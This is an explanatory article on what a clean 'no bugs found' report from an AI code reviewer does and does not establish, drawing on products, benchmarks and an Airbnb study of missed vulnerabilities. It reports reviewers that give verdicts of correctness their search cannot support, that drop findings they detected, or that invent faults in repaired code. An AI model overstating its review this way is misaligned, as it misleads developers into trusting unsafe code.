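# When an AI reviewer says code has no bugs or vulnerabilities

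## What a "no bugs found" verdict claims

In AI code review, a large language model reads source code and reports faults in it. Most of this happens on pull requests, which are changes to a codebase that a programmer submits for review before merging them. Traditionally, colleagues reviewed these changes, but GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor (the maker of an AI code editor) now all sell software that does so. GitHub says its reviewer, Copilot, usually takes under 30 seconds, while Anthropic's Code Review takes about 20 minutes on average.

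An AI security audit does the same work more broadly, usually across a whole codebase. The tool described in OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* first writes a threat model, which describes what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. It then uses that model to search for weaknesses and, where it can, tests suspected ones in an isolated copy of the software.

*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of the product, reports that in the company's own use the reviewer had findings on 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines and on 31% of those under 50 lines. The other 16% and 69% ended in a clean report, meaning a review that lists no problems, whether it is silent, contains the words "no issues found" or shows a passed check. A clean report is therefore the normal outcome for a small change. It establishes only that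 the reviewer listed no problems, but it is easy to read as an absence claim, the much stronger statement that something does not exist, in this case a bug or vulnerability in the code.

A bug is program behaviour that departs from what the program should do. A specification states what the program must and must not do, and people judge correctness against it. Much software has no written specification, so a reviewer has to guess at one from names, comments, tests and the description of the change. A vulnerability is a bug or design flaw that lets an attacker do something they should not be able to do. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the help page for a hosted audit service, includes the example of a request for order 123 that returns someone else's order. Ordinary customers may never notice, because they follow links to their own orders, but an attacker can type in a different number.

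A reviewer can be judged by its precision, the share of its reports that are real bugs, and its recall, the share of the real bugs present that it reports. If a change contains ten real bugs and the reviewer reports five problems, four of them real, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. The six bugs it missed are false negatives. When a reviewer reports no bugs, its precision is undefined and every bug in the code is a false negative. Anthropic's announcement reports that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but that figure is of little use for judging a clean report because it is evidence about precision (and imperfect evidence, since an engineer who ignores a bad comment doesn't mark it). A reviewer that commented only when it was nearly certain could match that figure and still miss most of the bugs.

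### One failing input and all the others

Suppose a function averages two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum. Computers commonly store a whole number in 64 bits, which allows values up to 2^63 − 1, a little over nine quintillion, if negative numbers are also allowed. If both inputs are 2^62, the sum is 2^63, which is one more than the maximum. In a language such as Java, the sum wraps round to −2^63, so the function returns −2^62, a negative average for two positive numbers.

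A single failing run proves that the code has a bug. Anyone can repeat the run without understanding the rest of the program, and later successful runs don't disprove the bug.

Showing that the function has no bug means showing that it gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. Testing it on ten thousand pairs of positive numbers below a billion would not expose the fault, because none of the sums would reach the limit. For most real programs, the claim also covers every state the program might be in when the input arrives, such as having an empty database or a second user editing the same record.

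"No vulnerability" also means that the code is safe from attackers, including ones with ideas the reviewer has never come across. A fault's rarity doesn't protect against them. If only one pair of numbers triggered a fault, it would probably never come up by chance during the life of the software, but someone who read the code and worked out the pair could send it on the first attempt.

The averaging function also returns 2 when given 2 and 3, because whole-number division drops the half. Whether that is a bug depends on what the function's author promised callers, so no one can decide without a specification.

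### Dijkstra's remark and its exception

The best-known statement of this asymmetry comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. At a NATO conference on software engineering in Rome in October 1969, he said that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Dijkstra (1970) gave a fuller version in *Notes on Structured Programming*, a typescript from Eindhoven, writing that people can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The typescript also carries the date August 1969, so he may well have written the line before he spoke in Rome. It reappeared on page 6 of the 1972 book *Structured Programming*, according to Paulson (1995).

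Dijkstra drew this conclusion from a calculation. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, which makes 2^54 possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. (His later lecture, *The Programming Task Considered as an Intellectual Challenge*, puts it at more than 30,000.) The circuit would perform almost none of those multiplications in its lifetime, but its users wanted every one to be right because, Dijkstra explained, nobody knows in advance which few they will ask for. People want a claim that software has no bugs for the same reason, but testing can only give them a list of the cases that worked.

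Dijkstra objected to trying every case because it would take too long, which implies an exception he did not state. When the inputs are few enough to test them all, testing can show the absence of bugs, at least if the program depends on nothing else and the tester knows the right answers. A function of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, which a laptop can run through in a moment. Computers can now test far more cases than they could in 1969. At a billion multiplications a second, testing all 2^54 cases of Dijkstra's circuit would take about 208 days on one processor, or less than a day on a few hundred.

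The averaging function is one line of arithmetic that reads no files and stores nothing between calls, but testing it on every possible input is still infeasible. Two 64-bit integers have 2^128 combinations, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, running them all would take about 10^22 years. A million machines working in parallel would still need about 10^16 years, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

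The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives two more exceptions. First, tests show whether code is correct for the inputs they cover, so checking a date function on every day within 10,000 years of today covers all the dates people care about. The essay also notes that this may not be enough for security, since an absurd date that corrupts memory is a bug even if no normal user would enter it. Second, testing can complete a proof. A programmer divides the inputs into classes, proves that a function that is right for one member of a class is right for all of them, and then tests one member of each.

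That last method is close to what Dijkstra wanted. His remark applied to a program treated as a black box, where the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. He proposed reasoning from the program's structure to show that if certain cases work, the rest must work too. An AI reviewer also reads the code, and a good reader can see from one line that the averaging function fails whenever the sum is too large, which covers all 2^128 pairs at once. Dijkstra's remark about testing is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a clean report. But a clean report seldom comes with an argument that anyone else could check, so its reader usually can't tell whether the reviewer reasoned through every case or overlooked the line.

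The more parts a program has, the less likely it is that all of them are correct. Dijkstra noted that if a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about p^N. Suppose a team merges a thousand changes after clean reports, and each report is 99.9% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all thousand changes are free of bugs is about 37%.

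Under Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Normally some programs meet a specification and others don't, so no reviewer that runs on a computer can judge correctly for every program whether it meets the specification.

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives a correct yes-or-no answer for every program. It does not stop anyone from proving a particular program correct. It also doesn't apply to restricted kinds of program, such as those with a small, fixed number of states, to tools that may answer "don't know", or to tools that allow false alarms so that they miss nothing. The theorem does not explain why a reviewer would overlook an overflow in a ten-line function.

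### How products present a clean report

The output developers see varies considerably. In the code editor Visual Studio, a Copilot review with no findings ends with the message "Copilot did not comment on any files", a literal description of the result. On GitHub's website, Copilot by default leaves a "Comment" review, which does not count towards the approvals a repository may require before merging.

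That default now has an alternative. Since 1 September, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment alone does not count as an approval. But administrators can turn on a setting, off by default and still in public preview, that lets Copilot submit approvals that count as a teammate's would. They can limit these approvals to certain file paths, and new commits cancel them. In a repository that requires one approval, Copilot's could be the only one. GitHub's *Application card*, a document on the proper use and limits of its AI agents, warns that Copilot may not identify all the problems in code, especially where changes are large or complex, and tells customers to supplement it with careful human review.

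According to Anthropic, when its Code Review tool finds nothing, the tool updates its check on the pull request (a status line that GitHub shows beside automated test results) to show that it detected no issues. It may also post a short confirmation comment. The tool never approves or blocks a change, and its check always ends as "neutral", even if the review crashed or ran out of time. Readers can distinguish a failed review from one that found nothing only by the check's title.

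Cursor's *Bugbot* uses the same word differently. Its check ends as "success" if it found no issues and no comments from earlier runs remain unresolved, and as "neutral" if it found some, if a newer commit cancelled the run or if it hit an internal error. A team that runs both products will see a clean report from one carry the label that usually means findings in the other. Software can read these labels as well. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user posted the output of an agent that decides on approvals, and a passed Bugbot check was among its inputs. (The agent declined to approve, because it could not find the review comment it expected alongside the check.)

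None of these labels shows which kinds of problem the reviewer would have reported. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex flags only issues of the two highest priorities, P0 and P1, so a review with no findings is no evidence about less serious issues. Code Review looks by default for bugs that would break production, and a repository's owners can list files and kinds of finding for it to skip. A reviewer can also detect a possible bug and not report it. Another thread on Cursor's forum, *Why does Cursor Bugbot keep a PR check neutral*, includes a log in which Bugbot's detection step found one potential bug, a filtering step followed, and the run ended with no bugs reported and the message "no new issues found".

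It isn't always obvious which code a "no bugs found" verdict covers. By default, Bugbot checks only what has changed since its last review, and Copilot doesn't review the code again after a new push unless someone has configured it to.

Security audits tend to be more explicit about what they covered. The tool in Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* writes a report with a section on what it did and did not examine. A separate file records which version of the code it scanned, at what level of effort, and how thoroughly it verified the run. OpenAI's Codex Security also shows coverage next to its findings. But Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can surface different findings, and calls the scans of its hosted service "stochastic by design". The hosted service also leaves findings that a user has dismissed out of later scans. Users can dismiss a finding because the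 company accepts the risk, so a later scan can report nothing while a known vulnerability is still in the code.

### Four claims of rising strength

An unqualified "this code has no bugs" is more than any of these products can back up. There are weaker claims that evidence can support, and it helps to know which one is on offer:

1. The reviewer reported nothing.
2. A stated search found nothing.
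3. The failure rate is below a stated bound.
4. A stated property holds, by proof, under stated assumptions.

A "no bugs found" verdict means that the reviewer reported no bugs. Its value as evidence depends on how often the same reviewer reports nothing on code that does contain bugs. This is a question of the reviewer's recall, which has to be measured.

A reviewer that describes its search specifies the version of the code, the files it checked, the kinds of fault it looked for, and how much effort it spent. For the averaging function, it might write "looked for arithmetic overflow in this file and found none". Readers can then at least see what the search didn't cover. The reviewer may still have missed a fault in what it did check, and a second run might find it.

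A bound on the failure rate requires a great many trials and a description of where the inputs came from. If a tester draws pairs at random from the full 64-bit range, about a quarter of them overflow, and the bug in the averaging function shows up almost at once. If the tester draws only positive numbers below a billion, the bug never shows up, and the tester can truthfully report a failure rate very close to zero for those inputs. That rate doesn't cover an attacker, who can choose inputs outside that range.

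Only a proof covers all 2^128 input pairs, and it covers them for one written property. According to the newsletter essay, a proof shows that a program conforms to a specification, not that it is correct, and a conforming program can still have bugs if the specification is wrong or incomplete, or if an assumption fails in practice, such as that no other program is writing to the same file. A specification can sound reasonable and still be incomplete. Suppose someone repairs the averaging function and proves that its result always lies between the two inputs. A function that simply returns its first input also satisfies that property.

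## How an AI reviewer arrives at an empty report

The reviewers that GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI sell are agents: language models that run in a loop. The model calls a tool to search the code or open a file, reads the result, and then either calls another tool or writes up its findings. The model can miss or discard a real bug at any point, and a clean report usually gives no sign that this happened.

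Suppose a pull request to an online shop's code adds a page that prints the invoice for an order. As in the example of order 123, the programmer forgot to check that the order belongs to the customer asking for it. To report this vulnerability, a reviewer has to receive the relevant code, open the files that show nothing else in the shop makes the check, suspect a problem, confirm it, and judge it worth a programmer's time.

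### Where a bug can drop out

A review starts with a prompt. GitHub builds Copilot's from the code changes, the pull request's title and description, and any instructions from the repository's owners. The changes arrive as a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. Most early AI reviewers saw only the diff and perhaps a little code around it, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025), OpenAI's account of how it trained the reviewer in Codex. Reviewing only the diff is fast, but the diff for the invoice page can't show whether another file checks ownership before the page runs. A GPT-5 model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when the OpenAI team gave it the whole repository and let it run code.

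Sometimes even the whole repository doesn't give a reviewer enough context to find a bug. After fixing a bug in Claude Code in April 2026, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the other repositories it needed for context, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic then began adding support for extra repositories to its code reviews.

A repository's owners can also steer a reviewer away from a bug without meaning to. Amazon's AWS Security Agent reads a file of filters before it reviews a pull request. The sample file in AWS's documentation lists paths to ignore and gives the agent "context hints". One hint is that the server generates a certain URL with a signed token, so there can be no server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. That may be true when someone writes the hint, but if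 a later change lets users supply the URL, the hint gives the reviewer a reason to dismiss the vulnerability that the change introduced.

Next, the agent chooses which files to open. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* reports that, in tests, reviews cost more and caught fewer issues after the company replaced the reviewer's search and reading tools with those of its command-line assistant. The new tools worked, but their instructions suited a general coding assistant, so the agent searched broadly, guessed at file paths and filled its working context with unrelated code. GitHub rewrote the instructions so that the agent would start from the diff, form specific questions, search for code that might answer them, and read only that code. The average cost of a review fell by about 20%, and GitHub says quality did not drop.

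An agent that chooses which files to read opens a file only if it has a question the file could answer. When reviewing an invoice page, for example, it might ask how other pages look up orders, find that they all check who owns the order, and notice that the invoice page doesn't. If it asks only whether the invoice page adds up the totals correctly, it will never open the other pages' files. The published review doesn't list the questions the agent didn't ask.

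The agent may also read the right lines and suspect nothing, or suspect something and lose track of it. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, earlier versions of Copilot's reviewer wrote up their findings only at the end and often "forgot" what they had found early on. The current version records issues as it reads. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer also missed more known bugs as they cut its thinking budget, and that its recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

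Most products then check each suspicion before reporting it. In Anthropic's Code Review, several agents look in parallel for different classes of issue, and a verification step compares their candidates with how the code actually behaves. This step is meant to remove false alarms, but it can also discard a correct finding. For example, the verifier might mistake the invoice page's login requirement for the missing ownership check. Owners can make verification stricter. Anthropic suggests requiring every claim about behaviour to cite a file and line, because a reviewer that infers behaviour from names will raise false alarms. The rule is sensible, but a reviewer can cite a faulty line more easily than a missing check.

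Findings that pass verification are then filtered by severity or confidence. Anthropic's command for reviewing code on a programmer's own machine has several effort levels. At "low" it reports only the highest-confidence findings, and from "medium" upwards it covers more. If the user doesn't type a level, the command reuses the last one typed, even if that was in an earlier session, and displays a notice. Two clean reports from the same command can therefore reflect different standards.

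The wording of the prompt also affects the filter. Anthropic warns in its guidance for Claude Opus 5 that the model may take an instruction such as "be conservative" literally and report less. A higher effort setting doesn't always help. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, found that a very high setting made Opus 5's comments more precise but reduced the share of issues they covered.

Finally, the product prints any remaining findings, and its output can claim more than the search supports. According to kaido-nuxt.pages.dev (2026), a blog that compares review prompts, OpenAI's prompt for Codex asks the model to end with a verdict that the patch is "correct" or "incorrect" and a confidence level. A model with no findings to list may therefore still claim that the code has no bugs or vulnerabilities.

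These losses multiply. If each of five steps (input, file selection, suspicion, verification and filtering) has an 85% chance of keeping a bug under consideration, the reviewer will report it only about 44% of the time, even though no single step looks bad.

A reviewer can return an empty report because it never opened the relevant file, because it suspected that the ownership check was missing but didn't say so, or because it found that another file enforces ownership and correctly ruled the problem out. Only in the last case is there good evidence that the invoice page is safe. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the trace, the record of what the reviewer opened and wrote.

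### Airbnb's test on its own vulnerabilities

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) compared traces with results. It tested three models on vulnerabilities that Airbnb, where both authors work, had already found and fixed in its own code. Public benchmarks mostly use artificial examples or published flaws in open-source software. They leave out faults that depend on a company's private code, such as gaps in an in-house system that controls who can see what.

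The vulnerabilities were reported by outsiders for a reward, by security firms that Airbnb hired to attack its systems, and by Airbnb's own engineers. The study includes only those with a recorded fix to the application's code. The vulnerability must be present just before its fix is merged and absent just after, so each fix provides a vulnerable version of the code and a fixed one.

They set the models two tasks. In the first, the model reviewed the pull request that had introduced a vulnerability. An AI tool searched the project's history for the likely pull request, and one of the authors checked its answer by hand. This left 40 pull requests. They excluded cases in which several changes had created the vulnerability together, for example where one pull request added unsafe code behind a switch and a later one turned the switch on. Real reviewers also face such cases, which are probably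 harder than average because no single change is dangerous alone.

In the second task, the model searched 49 repository states, each from just before a vulnerability was fixed. For each one, a model that had been told about the vulnerability first confirmed that it could detect the problem in the old code and not in the repaired code. This check removes doubtful cases, but it also favours vulnerabilities that a language model can recognise once told what to look for.

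The reviewing model was not told which vulnerability to find, or whether there was one. It could read files, list directories and search file names for up to 60 turns. GPT-5.5 then judged every review by comparing its findings with the original vulnerability report. It answered "yes" if acting on the findings would have substantially mitigated the problem, and otherwise "no" or "unknown". The discovery rate is the share of "yes" answers, so it measures recall. The table gives the rates with the original prompts, followed by 95% confidence intervals to show the uncertainty from having so few cases.

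| Model | 40 pull requests | 49 repository states |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1%) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0%) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0%) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7%) |

Even the best model missed almost half of the vulnerabilities in pull requests. Which model is best is much less certain, because only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests remained statistically significant after correction for seven comparisons. After GPT-5.5 studied the failures and rewrote the prompts, its own detection rate on pull requests rose to 57.5%, but that is a difference of two cases out of 40, which could easily be chance.

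The judge, GPT-5.5, is another source of uncertainty because it graded its own work as well as its competitors', and its verdicts were not checked against people's at any scale. It returned "unknown" for seven of Sonnet 4.6's pull request reviews. If all seven had been "yes", Sonnet's rate would have been 50%, nearly the same as GPT-5.5's. Each figure also comes from a single run, so a second run could give a different one.

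All the code belongs to one company, and both makers have since released newer models. The results also depend on more than the model. In CodeRabbit's *What Claude Opus 4.7 means for AI code review*, the same model, Opus 4.7, caught 68 of 100 known issues in different code, using a different review system. Airbnb's cases may be unusually hard, because each vulnerability had already got past whatever checks the company had when the code was merged. But the test can't include vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, and those may be harder still.

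### What the models did before they reported nothing

When a model missed the vulnerability in a pull request, it usually reported no security problems at all. It did so in 90% of Opus 4.7's misses and 74% of the misses by each of the other two models. In production, a developer would have seen a clean report on code with a confirmed vulnerability.

In 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 made no tool calls. It read only the diff in its prompt and returned an empty list. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found that these pull requests were mostly small changes, such as a different value on one line, a new feature switch or an edit to a configuration file. They say such changes are the most common source of access control vulnerabilities. One changed line may turn on thousands of lines of code that the diff doesn't show. Small pull requests are also the most likely to get a clean report.

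Sonnet 4.6 averaged 25 tool calls per pull request, against fewer than six for Opus, but it often stopped reasoning too soon. In some cases that GPT-5.5 caught, Sonnet found the relevant code and a plausible safeguard nearby, such as an access rule on a neighbouring function, but didn't check that the safeguard covered that code. In another case, both models found code that bypassed an access check. Sonnet described it as an unconventional way of writing the code, while GPT-5.5 determined that anyone could use it, without logging in, to carry out a privileged operation on behalf of any user.

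The prompt for pull requests also encouraged the model to report less. It instructed the model to report only problems that the diff had introduced, leave out certain categories of finding, and prefer missing theoretical issues over generating noise. The model also had to give each finding a confidence score and leave out anything below 0.7. Suppose it finds no ownership check on the invoice page but can't tell whether another service makes the check first. If it scores this suspicion at 0.6, the developer never sees it, even though the model has rated the vulnerability more likely than not to be real.

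That score is the model's own estimate. The study did not measure precision, so it can't show whether findings with a score of 0.7 are right seven times in ten. If a model is underconfident, a floor of 0.7 removes more real bugs than it would if the scores were accurate.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri think these instructions are the most plausible reason for so many empty reports. But they did not run the same cases without the instructions, so nobody knows how many suspected vulnerabilities the models left out. GPT-5.5 found more vulnerabilities than the other models under the same instructions, so the instructions can't account for the whole problem.

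For the repository task, the prompt told the model to map every point where data or requests enter the program, follow user input to dangerous operations, and check access control at each entry point. All three models made at least 80% more tool calls than on pull requests, and Opus 4.7 made almost three times as many. On pull requests, up to 68% of a model's misses came after fewer than five tool calls, compared with 7% or less for every model on repositories. The paper concludes that Opus was already capable of finding such vulnerabilities and that the pull request task did not elicit that ability.

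This is probably right, but the repository prompt also differed in other ways. It contained worked examples of vulnerabilities common at Airbnb and gave the model a set of files to audit, which the paper elsewhere calls a list of modified files. If these were the files the fix later changed, the model had a strong hint about where to look, and an ordinary scan of a codebase would do worse.

An AI reviewer can open the right file and still miss the vulnerability in it. In three repository cases, GPT-5.5 read a file that used the default settings of SnakeYAML, a library that turns text into Java objects. Under those settings, the text can specify which types of object the program creates, and an attacker can use this to run code on the server. The vulnerability is well known and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. GPT-5.5 didn't report it in any of the three cases, while Sonnet reliably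 found the same pattern. The authors suspect that GPT-5.5 lacked knowledge of this vulnerability, but its output would have been the same if it had recognised the pattern and wrongly judged it safe.

A reviewer can also miss a vulnerability while reporting others. When Sonnet missed the target in a repository, it still listed five findings on average. In one case, it missed a flaw that exposed private messages but reported eight problems with access checks in related parts of the same service. According to the paper, these may all be genuine, and a company would want to know about them. But a team that fixed all eight would still leave the private messages exposed, and might well think the service was safe.

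All three models consistently missed errors in business rules and ways to exhaust a server's resources. They also did not recognise outdated libraries with published vulnerabilities, which would have required looking up version numbers in an outside database. They could not identify data fields that were defined as confidential only in internal company rules, and they lost track of user input that passed through many services before doing harm. More effort would not fix all of these failures, because some of the necessary information isn't in the code.

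### Why developers tune reviewers to stay quiet

When GitHub began work on Copilot's reviewer in 2024, it aimed for thoroughness, but it came to believe that programmers prefer a few useful comments to many doubtful ones. GitHub now says "Silence is better than noise", and reports that 29% of Copilot's reviews contain no comments. Anthropic says that 54% of its own pull requests now get substantive review comments, so nearly half do not. OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex has written by itself. These figures come from different code, so they don't show which reviewer misses the most problems, but each depends partly on how sure the reviewer's developers want it to be before it comments.

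Trębacz and colleagues make the best case for this approach, arguing that defences often fail because people find them too slow or noisy and stop using them. High recall doesn't help a team that has switched the reviewer off. Even if the team leaves it on, a programmer who has chased several imaginary bugs may skip the comment about a real one. OpenAI therefore accepted what it calls "modestly reduced recall" in return for comments that programmers trust.

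They express the trade-off as a formula. Let p be the probability that a finding is correct, S the cost that a correct finding saves, V the cost of checking it, and F the damage from a false alarm. The expected value of reporting the finding is

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

This is positive when p is greater than (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose a finding takes 10 minutes to check, a false alarm does another 15 minutes' worth of damage, and a correct report saves an hour. The reviewer should report the finding if it is more than 33% likely to be right. It should not report a minor style problem that would save less than 10 minutes, even if it is certain.

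The same formula gives a much lower threshold for serious vulnerabilities, about 0.4% if a correct report saves 100 hours of work after a break-in. A false alarm could do far more than 15 minutes of damage if it erodes trust, but even at 10 hours the threshold is only about 9%. With the original figures, a floor of 0.7 makes sense only for bugs where a correct report saves about 21 minutes or less. OpenAI's argument therefore supports a high bar for small problems and a much lower one for dangerous ones, whereas Airbnb's prompts applied 0.7 to everything.

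The formula treats each finding separately, so it leaves out the combined work of checking many findings when the threshold is very low. At a threshold of 9%, a reviewer could send programmers ten false alarms for every real vulnerability. Someone who receives dozens of findings a week will not spend 10 minutes on each. A security team that has set aside time for an audit can check many more doubtful findings than a programmer waiting to merge a small change.

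The formula also leaves out the harm that results when people trust a clean report too much. It assigns a value of zero to withholding a finding, but a programmer who sees no comments may skip a check they would otherwise have made. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

When OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses automated checks designed to catch as many mistakes as possible. It accepts more false alarms from these checks because they don't waste a programmer's time. Users of the Codex reviewer can use their own instructions to change the balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms. OpenAI had already built an adjustable trade-off into CriticGPT, its 2024 model for finding errors in ChatGPT's code.

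Feedback from users tends to make reviewers comment even less. Anthropic uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to tune its reviewer, and GitHub tracks reactions along with whether programmers fix the issues that Copilot raises. Programmers can vote down a bad comment within minutes, but when the reviewer misses a bug, they have no comment to react to and may not discover the bug for months, if ever. GitHub also tests its reviewer on known issues, which does reveal misses. OpenAI says that fewer of its merged pull requests now need later bug fixes, though it gives no figure.

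Some measures of quality reward an empty report. *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes how OpenHands, which makes an AI coding agent, evaluates its review bot. OpenHands counts a pull request on which the bot makes no suggestions as having perfect precision, reasoning that some changes are fine. It defines recall as the bot's share of all the suggestions that programmers adopted, whether from the bot or from a person. If the bot makes no suggestions and no person notices the missing check on the invoice page, the bot gets perfect precision and its recall does not fall.

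## How often AI reviewers miss, and what a clean report is worth

Companies that make AI reviewers usually publish precision, the share of reported findings that are correct. Anthropic, for example, announced that less than 1% of findings were incorrect but gave no figure for missed bugs. Precision is easier to measure because programmers can check every finding, whereas nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real program. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI systems can do in vulnerability research, rates each system by its precision for the same reason.

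To measure recall, researchers need code with known bugs. Several teams measured it this way in 2026, and their results ranged from below 7% to about 80%.

### Tests on known bugs

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, compared 17 AI set-ups on one type of vulnerability, missing ownership checks like the one on the invoice page. People had reviewed 275 possible cases in four codebases and confirmed 144. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) reports precision between 68% and 89% but recall between 6.7% and 38.2%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest precision and the lowest recall. Almost nine in ten of its reports were right, but it missed about 14 out of every 15 vulnerabilities.

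Semgrep also ran its own product, which found 72.2%, and acknowledges that it has an interest in that result. Some of the other scores are hard to compare. Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic has restricted because of its hacking ability, found only 20 of the 144, but it ran inside a service that looks for many types of vulnerability, and Semgrep used a different method to match that service's findings to the known cases. The most telling result may be that GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. A recall figure therefore applies to a whole product rather than to the model alone.

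Recall was higher when reviewers looked at one change at a time. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 265 changes that had each introduced or failed to remove a vulnerability in one of nine widely used projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. For most of the changes, the team ran an attack that failed before the change, worked after it, and failed again once the code was repaired. The reviewers received the change, its commit message and the repository, with no hint about the flaw. Recall on this benchmark, SecPRBench, ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored too close to Grok 4.6 for the test to separate them.

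An agent got credit only if it explained the actual cause of the vulnerability. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the vulnerability but described a different fault. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program had already released. Four agents called this a memory leak and three called it a logic bug. A programmer who followed either diagnosis could mark the finding as resolved and leave the vulnerability in place.

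On average, the eight models found 73% of memory errors but only 52% of logic errors. Their combined recall was 70% for flaws that could be explained with one file and 39% for those that took five or more.

Ordinary bugs gave similar results. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from 1,000 review tasks in 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that a person had identified and fixed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging, but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. The lower figure matters more to a team that wants the AI to catch what its people miss. The researchers checked 40 tasks by hand and judged three invalid, so even a perfect reviewer might not score 100%.

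The same benchmark's standard prompt, like those in most products, asks only for important findings. When the researchers replaced it with one that encouraged a comprehensive search, bug detection improved by up to 5.8% at about 10% higher cost. On 800 further tasks in two large private codebases, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46% in the open-source projects.

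Models can also miss faults in code they have written. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used a solver, a program that searches for inputs meeting a mathematical condition, to prove that AI-written programs were vulnerable. A typical program multiplied two numbers to work out how much memory to reserve without checking that the product would fit, which could cause an overflow much like the one in the averaging function. They then asked five models to look for vulnerabilities in 89 of these programs, with each model reviewing its own code. The models caught 70 (78.7%), ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large.

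That is a high score for older models, but the test was fairly easy. The prompt asked specifically about security, and all 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that flagged every program would have scored 100%. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company whose tool supplied the proofs. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports a similar rate for three models from 2025, which each found 44 to 46 of the 56 vulnerabilities in code that developers had obtained from ChatGPT. The researchers had located all 56 with automatic scanners, so the test left out any vulnerabilities the scanners missed.

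Recall figures go out of date quickly. The share of bugs caught on CRBugBench rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5 five months later. Recall also depends on what counts as a bug. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites a recall of 20–32% for single tools on the code review benchmark c-CRAB and 73–77% for the strongest tool on another benchmark. The answers in c-CRAB come from human review comments, some of which concern matters of taste that a good reviewer might leave out.

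### Correct code that reviewers reject

A reviewer can get perfect recall by calling all code faulty, so a test of recall also needs correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware designs written as code. Each pair had one correct design and one with a bug, and the models reviewed each design separately, with its specification. Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Some of these rejections were based on a misunderstood rule of the programming language, and others on requirements that were not in the specification.

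These miss rates are far lower than those on pull requests, probably because the task was simpler. Each design was a single module with a written specification, and the model only had to answer "correct" or "buggy". A model could also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but identified the real fault in only 41%.

Models also made errors when they gave a verdict before reasoning. In 15 cases, the reasoning that followed contradicted the verdict. Gemma 4, for example, approved a circuit and then explained that the circuit performed the wrong operation. Asking for the reasoning first corrected all 15 answers and raised GPT-4.1's overall accuracy from 70% to 86%.

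*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five older models on short Python tasks and found that asking for explanations could make them reject more correct code. When GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, it rejected 26% of the correct solutions in one set. When it also had to explain each rejection and supply a fix, it rejected 73%, though the share of buggy solutions it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, which may be why the explanations didn't help.

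Models often still call code vulnerable after it has been repaired. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test by the security company AISLE on a memory bug in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight models found the bug. But when AISLE showed them the repaired code, only one consistently recognised it as safe, and three on every run invented reasons why it was still vulnerable.

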